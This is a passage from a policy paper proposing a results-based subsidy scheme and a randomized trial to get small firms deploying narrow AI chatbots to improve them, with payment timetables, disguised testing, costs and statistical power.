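Unlike returning a bottle, getting through a year without harm is mostly luck. The £360,000 in the table is based on a symbolic firm having a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year and a substantive firm 5 per cent. Changing practice then improves the firm's chance of getting its money back by only five percentage points, so the deposit has to be £360,000 for the expected gain to reach £18,000. If half of all incidents stay hidden, the deposit has to be twice as large. A deposit refunded for passing a test would be far smaller, but few firms would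 volunteer to pay one.

A small entry fee is more practical. With a 30 per cent false pass rate, a symbolic firm expects to make £2,000 from the £30,000 payment. A non-refundable fee of £2,000 would remove that profit and cut the ministry's net outlay to £25,000, the same saving as the better test. Firms pay the fee whether their implementation is symbolic or substantive, so it does not weaken the incentive to choose substantive implementation. However, it makes the cash problem worse for careful firms.

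Free testing is the best place to start because it is useful even if the ministry is wrong about *C* and *V*. If firms fix most of the faults once they know about them, as many Swedish companies seem to have done with wasted electricity, larger payments may be unnecessary.

### A scheme for small deployers

The scheme below is for firms with fewer than 250 employees whose AI system does a narrow job with clear right answers, as Cedar's does. Applicants must keep full logs, let independent reviewers read them, and submit whichever of their AI systems affects the most people. Firms that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or have signed an audit contract cannot apply.

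Before accepting a firm, a reviewer checks 300 real conversations from before the announcement. A firm with no more than two wrong answers probably needs no help and gets a report it can show to customers. The ministry then divides 300 of the remaining firms into three equal groups by lottery. One group gets £9,000 on certification, as in an ordinary subsidy. Another waits 30 months and gets no money in the meantime. The third follows this timetable:

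| Month | What happens | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm signs the agreement and receives the review of its conversations | £5,000 |
| 9 | Deadline for certification, by an auditor whom the ministry assigns | None |
| 10–12 | Disguised test of one risk, drawn at random from a published list of four | £12,000 for a pass |
| 22–24 | A second disguised test, with a new draw and new questions | £12,000 for a pass |

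In the example, with a 5 per cent false pass rate, a firm that does the work expects to receive £26,600, leaving it £1,600 better off. A symbolic firm expects to lose £800, so it has no reason to apply for this group's terms. The second test gives firms a reason to keep up the work after certification, but only if the cost of the second year's upkeep, minus what the firm gains from it, is less than £10,200.

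The ministry chooses the testers at random and pays them a fixed fee. They record every test conversation, and a university laboratory regrades a sample of the conversations from a randomly chosen fifth of the tests. Testers whose grades are less accurate earn less, as auditors did in Gujarat. A firm that takes the test honestly and fails keeps its £5,000, gets a list of its faults and can still earn the second payment. A firm that refuses a test or withholds its logs repays the £5,000. One that falsifies records or hides a serious incident repays everything and cannot apply again for five years.

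Testing would cost almost as much as the payments. A test long enough to allow for a few errors takes about 14 days, and a second test takes perhaps nine because the dummy bookings already exist. Together they cost about £26,000 per firm, or £53,000 including the payments, which is slightly more than the £50,000 per changed firm in the earlier certificate example. But the £50,000 figure is based on the assumption that 30 per cent of newcomers change their practice. Testing should get cheaper if firms with similar chatbots can share the preparation, or if language models play the customers and grade most of the answers while people check a sample.

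The ministry has to pay the £5,900 up front in the first table only because the firm must buy a £12,000 certification audit that is worth £5,000 to it. If the trial shows that the audit adds nothing to the test, the ministry could drop the requirement and save that money.

#### Measuring the effect

A lottery assigns firms to groups, so the groups should be much alike at the start, and later differences are probably due to the payments. In months 15 and 30, reviewers check another 300 real conversations at every firm without knowing which group the firm is in. The last review is six months after the final payment, to show whether any improvement lasts. The ministry has to count every firm in its original group, including those that drop out or fail, or the paid groups will look better than they are.

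Suppose firms give wrong answers 4 per cent of the time on average, and their rates vary with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 100 firms in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the average to 2.7 per cent, but it could easily miss a smaller fall. The payments, tests, certificate subsidies and three rounds of reviews would cost about £8.4 million, excluding administration and the reviews of firms that do not enter the lottery.

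The comparison between the certificate group and the waiting group matters most for existing policy. If both groups improve equally, the £9,000 subsidy has bought certificates without changing practice. Reviewers should also score outcomes that don't affect the payment, such as needless refusals and pressure to buy. If the third group gives fewer wrong answers but does worse on these outcomes, effort has shifted to what the test measures.

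Reviewers must tell every firm, including those in the waiting group, about any dangerous fault they find. Some firms in the waiting group will therefore fix more than they otherwise would have, so the trial may understate what the payments achieve. The trial also cannot show how many firms each offer would attract on its own, because firms apply before knowing which group they will join. To find that out, the ministry could advertise the £9,000 certificate subsidy in some regions and the results-based payments in others, and compare who applies.
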